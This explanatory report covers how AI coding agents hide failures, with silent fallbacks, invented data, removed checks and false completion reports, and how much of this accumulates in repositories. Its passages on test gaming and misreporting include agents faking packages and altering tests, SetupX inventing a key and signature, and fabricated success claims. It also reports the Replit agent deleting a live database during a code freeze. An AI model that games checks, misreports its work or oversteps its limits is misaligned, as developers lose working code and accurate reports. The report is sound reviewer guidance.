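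*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub. It classes 13 as "evasive repair", in which the agent hides a failure instead of fixing the bug that caused it. In one case, the agent dealt with a type mismatch by commenting out the validation code and leaving TODO notes in its place. The low count is weak evidence of how often this happens, because users can report only what they notice.

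*OmniCode*, a coding benchmark by Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), has a separate category for wrong patches that remove or reverse safety checks. Typical signs include deleting a check that a user's account is active or has a usable password. Most of the wrong patches came from small or older models, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, so these changes are worth looking for but are weak evidence about current agents.

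An exception handler can disable a check without deleting it. In Wu's system, an automated tool added a line to eight scripts but left out the import that the line needed. Each script raised a `NameError`, and a handler caught it and skipped the new validation step. All eight scripts still passed their tests and syntax checks.

A deleted check leaves no trace in the running program, but the pull request shows the removed lines. Reviewers who read only the new code will miss them.

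### Wrapping an error until its cause is lost

The mildest form does report that something failed. Suppose the shop's checkout page gets its prices from the order service over the network, and the order service handles a failed lookup like this:

```python
try:
    price = get_shipping_price(postcode, weight_grams)
except ShippingPriceUnavailable:
    return {"error": "Bad gateway"}, 502
```

The checkout page receives only status code 502 and a vague message, so its developers can't tell whether the delivery company is down, the shop's account has expired or the company's reply contained no price. The original error attached to `ShippingPriceUnavailable` would show the cause, but it isn't included in the response sent to the checkout page.

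An error's cause can be lost in stages as the error passes between programs. A daily summary in Wu's system failed two days running with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The system had switched from its main AI provider to a backup, and earlier jobs had used up the backup's free quota. The first program to receive the quota message placed it inside a 502 error. The second did not read the message, and the third kept only the error number and its standard description. Each step was reasonable by itself, but the alert that reached Wu did not mention the quota.

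Customers don't need to see the original error, which may contain sensitive details. The order service should write it to the log before sending the short reply.

### Whether AI-written code hides more errors than human code

Parris built a scanner with 15 checks for hidden failures, 13 of them automatic, and ran it on 955 AI-written files and 955 human-written ones of similar size in the same languages. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI-written code and 0.242 in the human-written code.

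| Findings | AI-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Exception handling | 263 | 185 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Empty values that could mean failure | 30 | 32 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

The AI-written files did clearly worse on exception handling, but not on fallbacks or empty values, and the human files had more unsupervised background tasks. The scanner assigns severity by fixed rules that don't account for whether the author intended the behaviour, and Parris accepts that some of the code it flags is deliberate. An earlier comparison of 300 files per group showed almost no difference in Python, but in the larger one, AI-written Python files had more than twice as many serious findings per file. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which files the researcher picks.

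### Silent failures in a running system

Wu's system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and used eight AI providers. By June 2026 it had 4,286 tests and 827 automated checks of its setup and behaviour. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator showed no problem. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days.

Some of the checks were themselves failing silently. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a differently named field. For months, the program ran an empty piece of code for those 67, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed. The summary of results also counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it could show that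 every rule held while many of the checks were broken.

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system sent them, for example when a daily summary seemed shallow or didn't arrive. Tests found almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that a test catches early never becomes a silent failure. The 70% figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator.

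The study can't show that AI caused these faults. Claude helped to build the system and wrote much of the paper, but Wu does not say what share of the code Claude wrote or compare its faults with those in human-written code. Only five of the 22 incidents fall into Wu's category of swallowed errors and lost causes. Others came from macOS quirks or forgotten deployment steps. The study is better evidence of how long hidden errors can last, even in a heavily tested system, than of how often coding agents write them.

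### When a fallback is right

If the shop's owners decide to charge a flat rate during an outage, the code can do so openly:

```python
def quote_for_checkout(postcode, weight_grams):
    try:
        price = get_shipping_price(postcode, weight_grams)
        return ShippingQuote(price, estimated=False)
    except ShippingPriceUnavailable:
        logger.exception("Charging the flat delivery rate")
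        flat_rate_orders.increment()
        return ShippingQuote(FLAT_RATE, estimated=True)
```

This fallback is sound first of all because the owners chose it. Whether to charge a flat rate, offer free delivery or stop taking orders is a product decision, because it affects customers and revenue. An agent can suggest a fallback, but it lacks information about how much money the owners are willing to lose. With a flat rate of $8 and a typical mix of parcels, the three-hour outage would cost the shop almost nothing, because the overcharges and undercharges would cancel out.

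The fallback is also visible. The `estimated` label lets the checkout page tell the customer that the price is an estimate, `logger.exception` records the original error for the developers, and the counter shows staff how many orders have used the flat rate. The handler catches only the exception that means "no usable price", so a misspelled variable name would still stop the function.

The fallback also needs a test, which can simulate a broken connection and confirm that the function returns the flat rate with the right label. Without one, the fallback may first run during a real outage, when a mistake in it will do the most harm.

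Finally, the substitute has to be safe to act on. A wrong delivery price costs a few dollars, but if a hospital's system cannot load a patient's allergies and shows an empty list, a doctor may conclude that the patient has none. A door lock or payment system that can't check someone's permission should refuse access, even though this will sometimes inconvenience someone who is authorised. In such cases the program should stop and report the failure, because no invented answer is safe.

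### Defensive code and Goedecke's objection

Production code needs to be defensive because networks fail, users leave fields empty and files arrive damaged. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes an instruction for agents to test their code with empty, negative and malformed inputs, then choose deliberately how it should respond, for example with a specific error or a documented substitute value. Under the same instruction, agents must put checks where data enters the program instead of scattering them, and confirm that valid input still works, because a check that rejects valid input is a new bug.

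Goedecke objects more narrowly to fallbacks that nobody asked for. In Goedecke's experience, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot add them constantly. For example, an agent building a spam detector will include a basic keyword search in case the more sophisticated approach fails. Goedecke considers this most harmful in prototypes. A developer trying out an idea usually judges it by its results and doesn't read every line, so a hidden fallback can make a broken or mediocre idea look better than it is. Goedecke guesses that training produced the habit, since code with a fallback is more likely to run successfully.

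Goedecke finds fallbacks in production code annoying but easy to remove before opening a pull request. But a developer has to read the code closely enough to find them first, and an engineer who merges an agent's work from a phone may not do that.

Goedecke's evidence is personal experience, but a benchmark supports part of the complaint. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 200 pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in a single fact that decided whether a precaution made sense. In a quarter of the pairs, one version contained evidence that a particular failure could not happen, such as data types that ruled out invalid input. This evidence reduced the share of runs with unnecessary precautions by less than a quarter, from 39.2% when it was missing or reversed to 30.2% when it was present.

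The models differed widely. On the versions that ruled out the failure, the rates were:

| Model | Runs with an unnecessary precaution |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% |

These precautions include repeated checks as well as guards and fallbacks in the code, so the figures are not rates of silent fallbacks. Luo and colleagues also asked 20 experienced developers to rate working solutions without telling them which model produced each one. For this kind of task, solutions with an unnecessary precaution scored 2.72 out of 5 on average, and the others scored 3.82. The developers would have accepted 45% of the solutions with an unnecessary precaution unchanged, compared with 78% of the others.

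A guard that returns a default for an impossible failure will hide that failure if a later change makes it possible, even though the guard may look harmless when it is written. It is better to handle failures that can really occur, where the program meets the outside world, and to let unexpected ones stop the operation.

### Questions to ask about a fallback

A reviewer who finds a substitute value or method can ask:

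- Which failures trigger it, and would a misspelled variable name trigger it too?
- Who decided that the program should continue, and did that person have the authority to make that choice?
- Can the caller tell the substitute from a real result?
- Will the customer or user know, if it affects what they pay or decide?
- How would the people running the service learn that the fallback is active, and how soon?
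- Does the log keep the original error?
- Which test forces the failure and checks what happens next?
- What would it cost if the fallback ran for three hours, or for three months?

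## How to recognise fake data and unfinished work presented as complete

A silent fallback has to return something, so an agent that has no real value may invent one. Fake data can also enter a service without any failure, for example when nobody replaces the sample data from an early version. Because the values look real, a reviewer has to check where each one comes from as well as whether it is plausible.

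### Sample data and placeholder functions

Developers have good reasons to use sample data. Someone building the shop's page of pickup points may not yet have the delivery company's list, and a few invented entries are enough to test the layout:

```python
PICKUP_POINTS = [
    {"name": "Test Shop", "street": "123 Main Street"},
    {"name": "Example Kiosk", "street": "456 Oak Avenue"},
]
```

Nobody remembered to remove the entries before the page went live, so customers can send parcels to places that don't exist. Fake data of this kind is usually the easiest to find, because the names are obviously made up and the entries are together in one file.

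A placeholder function stands in for code that its author has not written yet:

```python
def address_is_deliverable(address):
    # TODO: ask the delivery company
    return True
```

A safer placeholder would raise Python's `NotImplementedError`, which stops the program with a clear message. This one approves every address. A developer who opens the file will see the warning comment, but the checkout code receives only `True`, as it would from a real check that passed.

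### A plausible constant

In this version of the shipping function, a failed lookup produces a fixed price:

```python
def get_shipping_price(postcode, weight_grams):
    try:
        response = requests.get(
            PRICE_URL,
            params={"postcode": postcode, "weight": weight_grams},
            timeout=5,
        )
        return Decimal(str(response.json()["price"]))
    except Exception:
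        return Decimal("7.90")
```

The agent may have copied the figure from the test's mock, in which case the test passes even if the lookup code is broken.

The three-hour outage affected 6,000 orders with a true average price of $8. Charging zero for them cost the shop $48,000. With a constant price of $7.90, the shop would have collected 6,000 × $7.90 = $47,400. The shortfall of $600, or 1.25%, is easy to miss in the monthly accounts.

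The small total hides larger errors for individual customers. If half the parcels should have cost $4 and the other half $12, then 3,000 customers pay $3.90 too much and 3,000 pay $4.10 too little. The overcharges come to $11,700 and the undercharges to $12,300, so they almost cancel out.

A zero is also easier to notice on a single order. Some customers will wonder why delivery is free, and the shop can easily set an alarm for orders with no delivery charge. A price of $7.90 looks normal to customers and would not trigger any sensible price alarm. If every request fails, perhaps because the shop's account details are wrong, the shop will charge $7.90 for every delivery indefinitely.

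DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, gives a similar example in its January 2026 catalogue of nine failure patterns. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. They described what they wanted, looked at the result and asked for changes, as a user who doesn't read code would. They recorded every failure, from small display bugs to crashes, and sorted the hundreds they found into the nine patterns. The tests date from November 2025 or earlier, and Claude and Cline both used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

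The patterns cover page layout, the app's memory of what the user has done, business rules, databases, connections to outside services, security, repeated code, awareness of the rest of the codebase, and error handling. In the example for outside services, a journal app had a button labelled "Generate AI Summary", which was supposed to write a short title for the user's entry. The app needed an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer to an outside service. The agent put in a placeholder key instead of asking for a real one, so the call failed, and the app displayed a fixed sentence that began "Today was a good day". A user who had written about a pleasant day might believe it, so the fault is easier to spot when the entry is about something sad, such as a funeral.

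In the catalogue's example of poor error handling, the same button leaves the user looking at "Generating…" while the error appears only in the developer console. This error is hidden too, but the user can at least tell that the summary never arrived. The catalogue is a useful list of things to look for, but it doesn't show how common they are, because DAPLab chose the applications itself and doesn't report the number of failures for each pattern.

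### Values invented to fit a format

Some fake values exist only because a form, a file or another program requires something in a particular place. The delivery company rejects requests without a weight, and some of the shop's products have no recorded weight. An agent can make the rejections stop with one line:

```python
weight_grams = product.weight_grams or 500
```

The delivery company now returns a real price, but for a 500-gram parcel. If the product is a 12-kilogram table, the shop charges far too little, even though the request succeeds without an exception.

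Jamie Twiss tested how models deal with missing data in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum from January 2026. The models received a short Python program that failed because it referred to a column that was not in the data:

```python
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1
```

Twiss asked each model ten times to fix the error and to reply with code only. No change to the code can supply the missing column, so the best answer exposes the problem. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mostly did this. GPT-5 replaced the missing column with the row number every time. The program then ran without an error and filled the new column with meaningless numbers. Twiss suspects that the way newer models are trained causes this.

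Ten trials are enough to show a difference on this prompt. If GPT-5 exposed the problem half the time, there would be about a one in 1,000 chance that it never did so in ten attempts. But ten repeats of one question can't show how a model handles missing data in general, let alone that coding assistants as a whole are getting worse.

The column's name is a more serious problem with the test. The program uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and pandas calls its row labels the "index". A developer who wrote `index_value` may have meant the row number, so GPT-5's guess was not absurd. The same guess would have been much harder to defend for a column called `customer_age`, and a better test would include several names like that. The instruction to return only code also discouraged explanations, although the older models exposed the problem under the same instruction.

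Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Twiss's test on later models. The closest equivalent, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, also gave agents a task with no honest solution. The agents had to prepare a program so that its tests would run and pass, but the program needed a package they could not obtain. In one case the package was on a company server they could not reach, and in the other they lacked the server's certificate. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each made the tests pass in all 16 of their runs, which was possible only by faking the package or changing the tests.

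This result avoids the ambiguity of Twiss's column name, because a missing package has no other plausible interpretation. However, Matter classified the runs by whether the tests passed, so an agent that openly described its substitute would still count as cheating. The instructions also asked for passing tests, although the agents could report in their final message that the setup had failed.

In another of Matter's experiments, a test checked a digital signature that depended on a secret key missing from the code. SetupX, an agent that prepares software to run, searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then made one up, wrote a fake package that returned it, and changed the signature that the test expected. The test passed because the invented key, package and signature were consistent with one another. In three other programs whose missing parts were publicly available, SetupX found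 and restored the real ones.

Agents can also invent values when they answer a question directly instead of writing code. *SilentProbe* (2026) had agents query live web services that sometimes failed without reporting an error, for example by returning no rows for an unfamiliar search term. These failures led to a made-up figure in 12% of cases, though most of the answers expressed some doubt.

### False reports of completion

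An agent's closing message can also be false. The agent may write that the shop is connected to the delivery company when the checkout still uses a mock, or that the connection works when nobody has tried it. Developers who don't follow each step rely on this message to decide what to check.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about work that people had handed over to agents, and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 679 of these, or 10.3%, the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent reported that all the work was done, but in one of 15 files it had defined the new function and no other code called it.

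The 10.3% measures complaints, and people are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating failures. To check this, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asked which they had encountered. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the users' experience. The users judged false reports of an agent's actions to be serious and hard to notice, though at most 17 people rated each type of failure.

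A random sample gives a better idea of how often reports are wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. The 37% includes mistaken explanations and misread results as well as false claims of success. It also mostly reflects Claude models, since they wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.

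Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69.3% had overstated success. In one case, a program kept failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block began with one. The agent had changed the program but had not checked whether the change worked.

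The problem may be becoming more prominent. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions recorded up to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate reports, and that share grew even as the overall rate of episodes fell.

Agents are especially likely to falsely claim success when they are stuck. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks by seven models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B. In 26% of the failed attempts, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. A reviewer should therefore be more suspicious of a claim of success after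 a long series of failed repairs.

An agent's admission of failure is more trustworthy than its claim of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run, so the last edit could have broken the program even if earlier versions worked.

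Reports can also mislead by omission. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents told to review sets of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with the agent either claiming a full review or not mentioning the unread files.

### Fake data in live services

Reliable accounts of invented data reaching real users are scarce, perhaps because companies that discover the problem have little reason to publicise it. The best-known candidate is a July 2025 incident involving the coding agent of Replit, an online platform for building and running software. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app and posting publicly about the work. According to Gizmodo, the agent was already overwriting the app and generating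 fake output by the fourth day. On the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reports, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

The evidence for the different parts of the story varies:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the production database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
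| The agent was wrong that the data could not be restored | Lemkin later recovered the data, and Masad said that backups existed |
| The deletion affected records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | The agent's own statement |
| The agent invented more than 4,000 users | Lemkin's account |

The deletion is well established. Fortune (2025) quotes Masad calling it "unacceptable", and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports the statement about backups. Lemkin recovered the data, so the agent's advice was false, but the agent may have lacked information about the recovery options. Its count of the deleted records is also weak evidence, because it had just been wrong about the database.

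The invented users matter most here, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the deletion. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) and Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) both rely on Lemkin, so neither independently confirms his account. Lemkin was there and may well be right, but Masad's statement confirmed only the deletion. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent damaged a live service, but weaker evidence that fake data reached anyone who depended on it.

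*After months with Claude Code, the biggest time sink isn't bugs*, a summary of a developer's Reddit post, contains an anecdote that fits the pattern better. A program had failed to log in to an outside service from the start, but nobody noticed for three days because an exception handler returned sample data instead. The story is unverified, though the code it describes would behave this way.

### Signs to look for

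None of these signs proves that data is fake, but each is a reason to trace a value back to its source:

- A value is suspiciously round or occurs too often. Thousands of delivery charges of exactly $7.90 need an explanation, as do hundreds of products that all weigh 500 grams. The explanation may be innocent, such as a flat rate that the owners chose. Test doubles can contain the same kind of filler: in *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek replaced a realistic series of numbers with a series of ones.
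- Names, addresses or keys look like examples. "John Doe", "Test Shop", "123 Main Street" and `your-api-key` are normal in tests and documentation but not in code that serves customers. Comments such as "for now" or "replace later" often mark the same places.
- Results stay the same when the input changes. A letter to the next town and a 20-kilogram parcel to another country should not cost the same. In the journal app, two entries about very different days would have exposed the fixed summary.
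- An operation succeeds without network traffic. If the shipping function returns a price but the log shows no request to the delivery company, the price came from somewhere else. It could be a saved copy of an earlier reply, which is legitimate if it is recent enough. Putting an invalid key into a test copy of the service, with saved replies cleared, is a quick check, because a price that still appears can't have come from the delivery company.
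- The agent reports that something works, but its record contains no successful run of the final version. A run before the last edit doesn't count, and neither does a test that used a mock in place of the outside service.

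## How much of this builds up in real repositories

To learn how many maintainability faults accumulate in real projects, researchers have to identify which code an AI wrote and then search thousands of repositories automatically. Liu and colleagues have made the most detailed count of this kind. The figures below come from the latest version of their paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

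### Tracing an issue to an AI

The method has four steps:

1. Find commits that an AI signed. Git stores an author name, an email address and a message with each commit, and many coding tools leave their name in one of these, often in a line that begins "Co-authored-by". The researchers searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for such signatures, then scanned the full history of the repositories they found.
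2. Run static analysis on every file the commit changed, once on the version just before the commit and once on the version just after it. The researchers used Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep for security problems.
3. Keep only the issues that are new and sit on a line that the commit changed.
4. Look for each of these issues in the latest version of the repository, using the rule it broke and the code around it, since its line number may have changed.

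Suppose the shop's order service has an old broad exception handler on line 40. An agent inserts twelve lines above it, including a second broad handler on line 20, which moves the old handler to line 52. A comparison by line number alone would attribute both handlers to the agent. The third step excludes the old handler because the agent did not change its line.

Liu and colleagues kept repositories with at least 100 stars and ignored tests, documentation and configuration files. They limited the study to the five assistants with more than 10,000 signed commits: Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. This left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories.

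### What the tools found

| Type of issue | New issues | Share of all issues | Commits affected | Issues per affected commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 16.8 |
| Incorrect behaviour | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 17.5 |
| Security weaknesses | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 4.4 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 | 17.5 |

Only 9.1% of the 302,579 commits introduced any issues, and those that did introduced about 17.5 each, so the overall average of 1.6 issues per commit (484,366 ÷ 302,579) describes few real commits. Even if a team's repository is typical of the whole dataset, checking five AI-written commits at random has a 62% chance (0.909⁵) of finding no issues.

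Large commits probably explain part of this concentration, because Liu and colleagues counted issues per commit rather than per line. Repeated messages may explain another part. Undefined names account for 23,856 of the 28,931 cases of incorrect behaviour, and one missing import can produce a message at every line that uses it.

The choice of measure also affects which assistant looks worst. Gemini had the highest share of commits with an issue, at 14.8%, but Claude had the highest average, at 1.95 issues per commit. Devin had the lowest average, at 0.89. Developers may give these tools different work, so the figures don't rank the tools' abilities. (The five assistants' shares also imply an overall rate of 9.9%, slightly more than the paper's 9.1%.)

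Broad exception handling was the most common issue in AI-written commits. The tools found 41,374 cases, all in Python, making up 8.5% of all issues and 14.9% of Python issues. The count leaves out JavaScript and TypeScript code that hides errors in the same way. Like Parris's scanner, Pylint can't distinguish deliberate handlers from the rest, so these cases need review before they can be counted as hidden errors.

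The 484,366 issues include no fake data, because static analysis can't recognise it. The count also leaves out a program's overall design, so we can learn little from it about the kind of decline that SlopCodeBench measures.

AI-written commits removed issues too. They removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they added, a difference of 1.6%. But they added more incorrect behaviour than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security weaknesses as they removed. The count of removals is probably too high. A new issue counts only if it is on a changed line, but an old issue counts as fixed whenever the tools can't match it afterwards. If an agent's insertions push an old handler hundreds of lines down the file, the tools may fail to match its issue and count it as fixed. Even a small error of this kind could erase a net reduction of 1.6%, so the safest reading is that AI-written commits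 added about as many code smells as they removed.

### How many issues remain

Liu and colleagues found 105,364 of the 464,900 issues they could trace in the latest versions of the repositories, a survival rate of 22.7%.

| Time since the commit | Issues traced | Still present | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
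| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |

The oldest group's rate is almost the same as the average, but it should be the lowest if developers steadily worked through old issues. One explanation is that developers remove most issues within weeks and rarely return to the rest. However, the groups contain different projects, and a few very large commits could shift a whole group's rate. For example, the 23 repositories the researchers could not trace held about 4% of all the issues.

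The delay before a fix varies widely from case to case. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin passed a variable that did not exist, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The fix came 42 days later. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit in a search tool for CrewAI, a framework for building agents. If the other server never answers, the program may wait forever. The request was still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked.

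The true survival rate could be well above 22.7%, because an issue counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if nobody noticed the problem. The researchers also scanned side branches (separate copies of the code for work in progress), and an issue on a branch that nobody merged would presumably count as gone.

Errors in the software's labels create a larger uncertainty. Two of the researchers inspected 99 issues by hand, and the published error rates imply that the software had labelled 45 of them as still present and 54 as gone. Six of the 45 were in fact gone, and nine of the 54 were still present. If the same error rates applied to the full dataset, about a third of all issues would have survived. But the sample is a poor basis for a correction, because the software labelled 45% of it as surviving, twice the share in the full dataset. It is fairer to say that roughly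 a fifth to a third of issues survived than to give the figure as 22.7%.

### What the count leaves out

Many developers use AI without leaving a signature, and OpenAI's Codex may be the largest gap in the count. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) attributes 87% of the pull requests in the AIDev collection to Codex, but Codex is not one of the five assistants counted, probably because it rarely signs its commits. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports a marker on fewer than 2% of the commits in Codex's pull requests.

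A signature also doesn't prove that the AI wrote the whole change. Rahman and colleagues read 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, shared the work with a person in 21.8%, and made none of the substantive changes in 6.2%, where a person made them all. The rest were unclear.

Some of the issues are false alarms. In the hand-checked sample of 99, 85.9% were real, which would make about 416,000 of the 484,366 issues real and 68,000 false. Because the sample was so small, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 376,000 to 443,000. Liu and colleagues also report that their method found 100% of the real issues, but the sample contained only issues that the tools had already flagged, so it can't show how many they missed.

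The most important omission is a comparison with human-written code. So many people use AI without leaving a trace that Liu and colleagues did not trust any group of commits to be human-written. We therefore can't tell from their count whether people would have introduced fewer issues or removed them sooner. Earlier research that they cite found that code smells also persist for a long time in human-written code.

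### Projects before and after they adopt AI

Another approach looks for a change in the whole project, which avoids having to identify who wrote each line. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub repositories whose developers had added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study used the date of that file as the adoption date, which for most repositories fell between August 2024 and March 2025. It then selected 1,380 similar repositories without such a file and followed both groups until August 2025.

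The comparison subtracts whatever would probably have happened anyway. Suppose that warnings from a static analysis tool rise from 100 to 150 in the projects that adopt Cursor, and from 100 to 115 in the others. The method credits Cursor only with the excess, 150 ÷ 115 = 1.30, or a 30% increase. These were the actual estimates:

| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor | Statistically significant? |
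|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

The extra lines came almost entirely in the first two months, but the extra warnings and complexity stayed. Warnings and complexity were measured as totals for the whole codebase, and a larger codebase normally has more of each. When He and colleagues controlled for codebase size in a second model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the increase therefore came from having more code, and only a small part from code that was more complex for its size. The total still matters to maintainers, who have to look after all of the code.

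A configuration file shows only that someone tried Cursor. Some developers may have given it up after a week, and developers in the comparison group may have used other AI tools. Either would make the estimates too small. In line with this, the effects on warnings and complexity were stronger in repositories where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits. The models Cursor used then are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

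*GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) compared trends in 1,091 open-source Python repositories before and after the spread of generative AI, and found that the effect depends on project size. In small and medium projects, code debt began to grow faster. In large projects, code debt stayed stable, architectural debt (problems in how the main parts of a program fit together) fell faster than before, and design debt rose. Large projects may have more reviewers and stricter automatic checks, but the study's design can't confirm this or separate AI's effect from anything else that changed in the same period. Half of the Cursor projects in He and colleagues' study had three contributors or fewer, so its results fit the pattern for small projects.

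The largest dataset comes from two companies that sell tools to software teams, GitClear and GitKraken. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) summarises their analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026:

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
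| Moved code, a sign of reuse | −70% |
| Changes to code untouched for a year or more | −74% |

The 47% figure is the closest available measure of a trend in hidden errors. It covers exception handlers, operators that quietly skip missing values, and functions with no real content. Like Pylint's count, it includes legitimate uses of these.

The companies compared all code over time, not AI-written code with human code. Only a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. If duplication in human code had stayed the same and commits of both kinds were equally large, duplication in AI-assisted commits would have to be 4.2 times the old level to raise the overall level by 81% (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81). This is possible, but unmarked AI use and changes in how people work probably explain some of the rise.

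GitClear's figures also depend heavily on the definition of duplication. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that in an earlier study of 211 million lines, copied code slightly more than doubled, from 8% to 18% of changes. According to LeadDev, the same study found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024. GitClear sells code measurement, so it has an interest in alarming results, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the analysis on private repositories. Those repositories are also the data's main strength, because the academic studies here use only public code.

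He and colleagues found a small and uncertain effect on duplication, which does not necessarily contradict GitClear's 81% figure. They measured the duplicated share of the whole codebase, using a tool that usually ignored copies shorter than ten statements. GitClear looked at new changes and counted copies of five lines or more. Short copies in recent code would raise GitClear's figure but barely change the share for the whole codebase.

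### What happens to code after the merge

Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code from merged pull requests in 215 repositories until someone changed them or 2025 ended. Agents' lines were 17% less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same repositories when every pull request had equal weight, but there was no significant difference when every line had equal weight. If AI-written code were much worse, developers might have to replace it sooner.

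Counting by line can give a very different result from counting by pull request. In the researchers' example, a repository has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, and someone reformats them all a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. Developers have then changed 91% of the human code if it is counted by line, but 1% if it is counted by pull request. The real data are also skewed, since one pull request contains about 42% of all the lines from Devin.

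In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) counted later commits to whole files instead. They compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by humans in the same 100 repositories. Agents' files received about half as many commits as human files in the first month, but the gap narrowed after that. Over the whole period, agents' files averaged 3.0 commits and human files 3.3. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to human files.

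These results suggest that developers don't throw AI-written code away soon after merging it, but they are weak evidence of its quality. As Sawada and colleagues point out, developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and some of the files may hardly be used. The version of the shop's function that always returns a price of 7.90 would score well on such a measure, because nobody would have a reason to change it.

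A later correction is a more direct sign of a fault. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether developers or agents had to fix a merged pull request within 30 days. They first looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files, and found them for 22.9% of 4,505 agent pull requests. People and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the changes to see whether the later one corrected the earlier one. They confirmed a correction for only 4.5% of the agent pull requests, so counting by labels and file names alone would have given a figure about five times too high.

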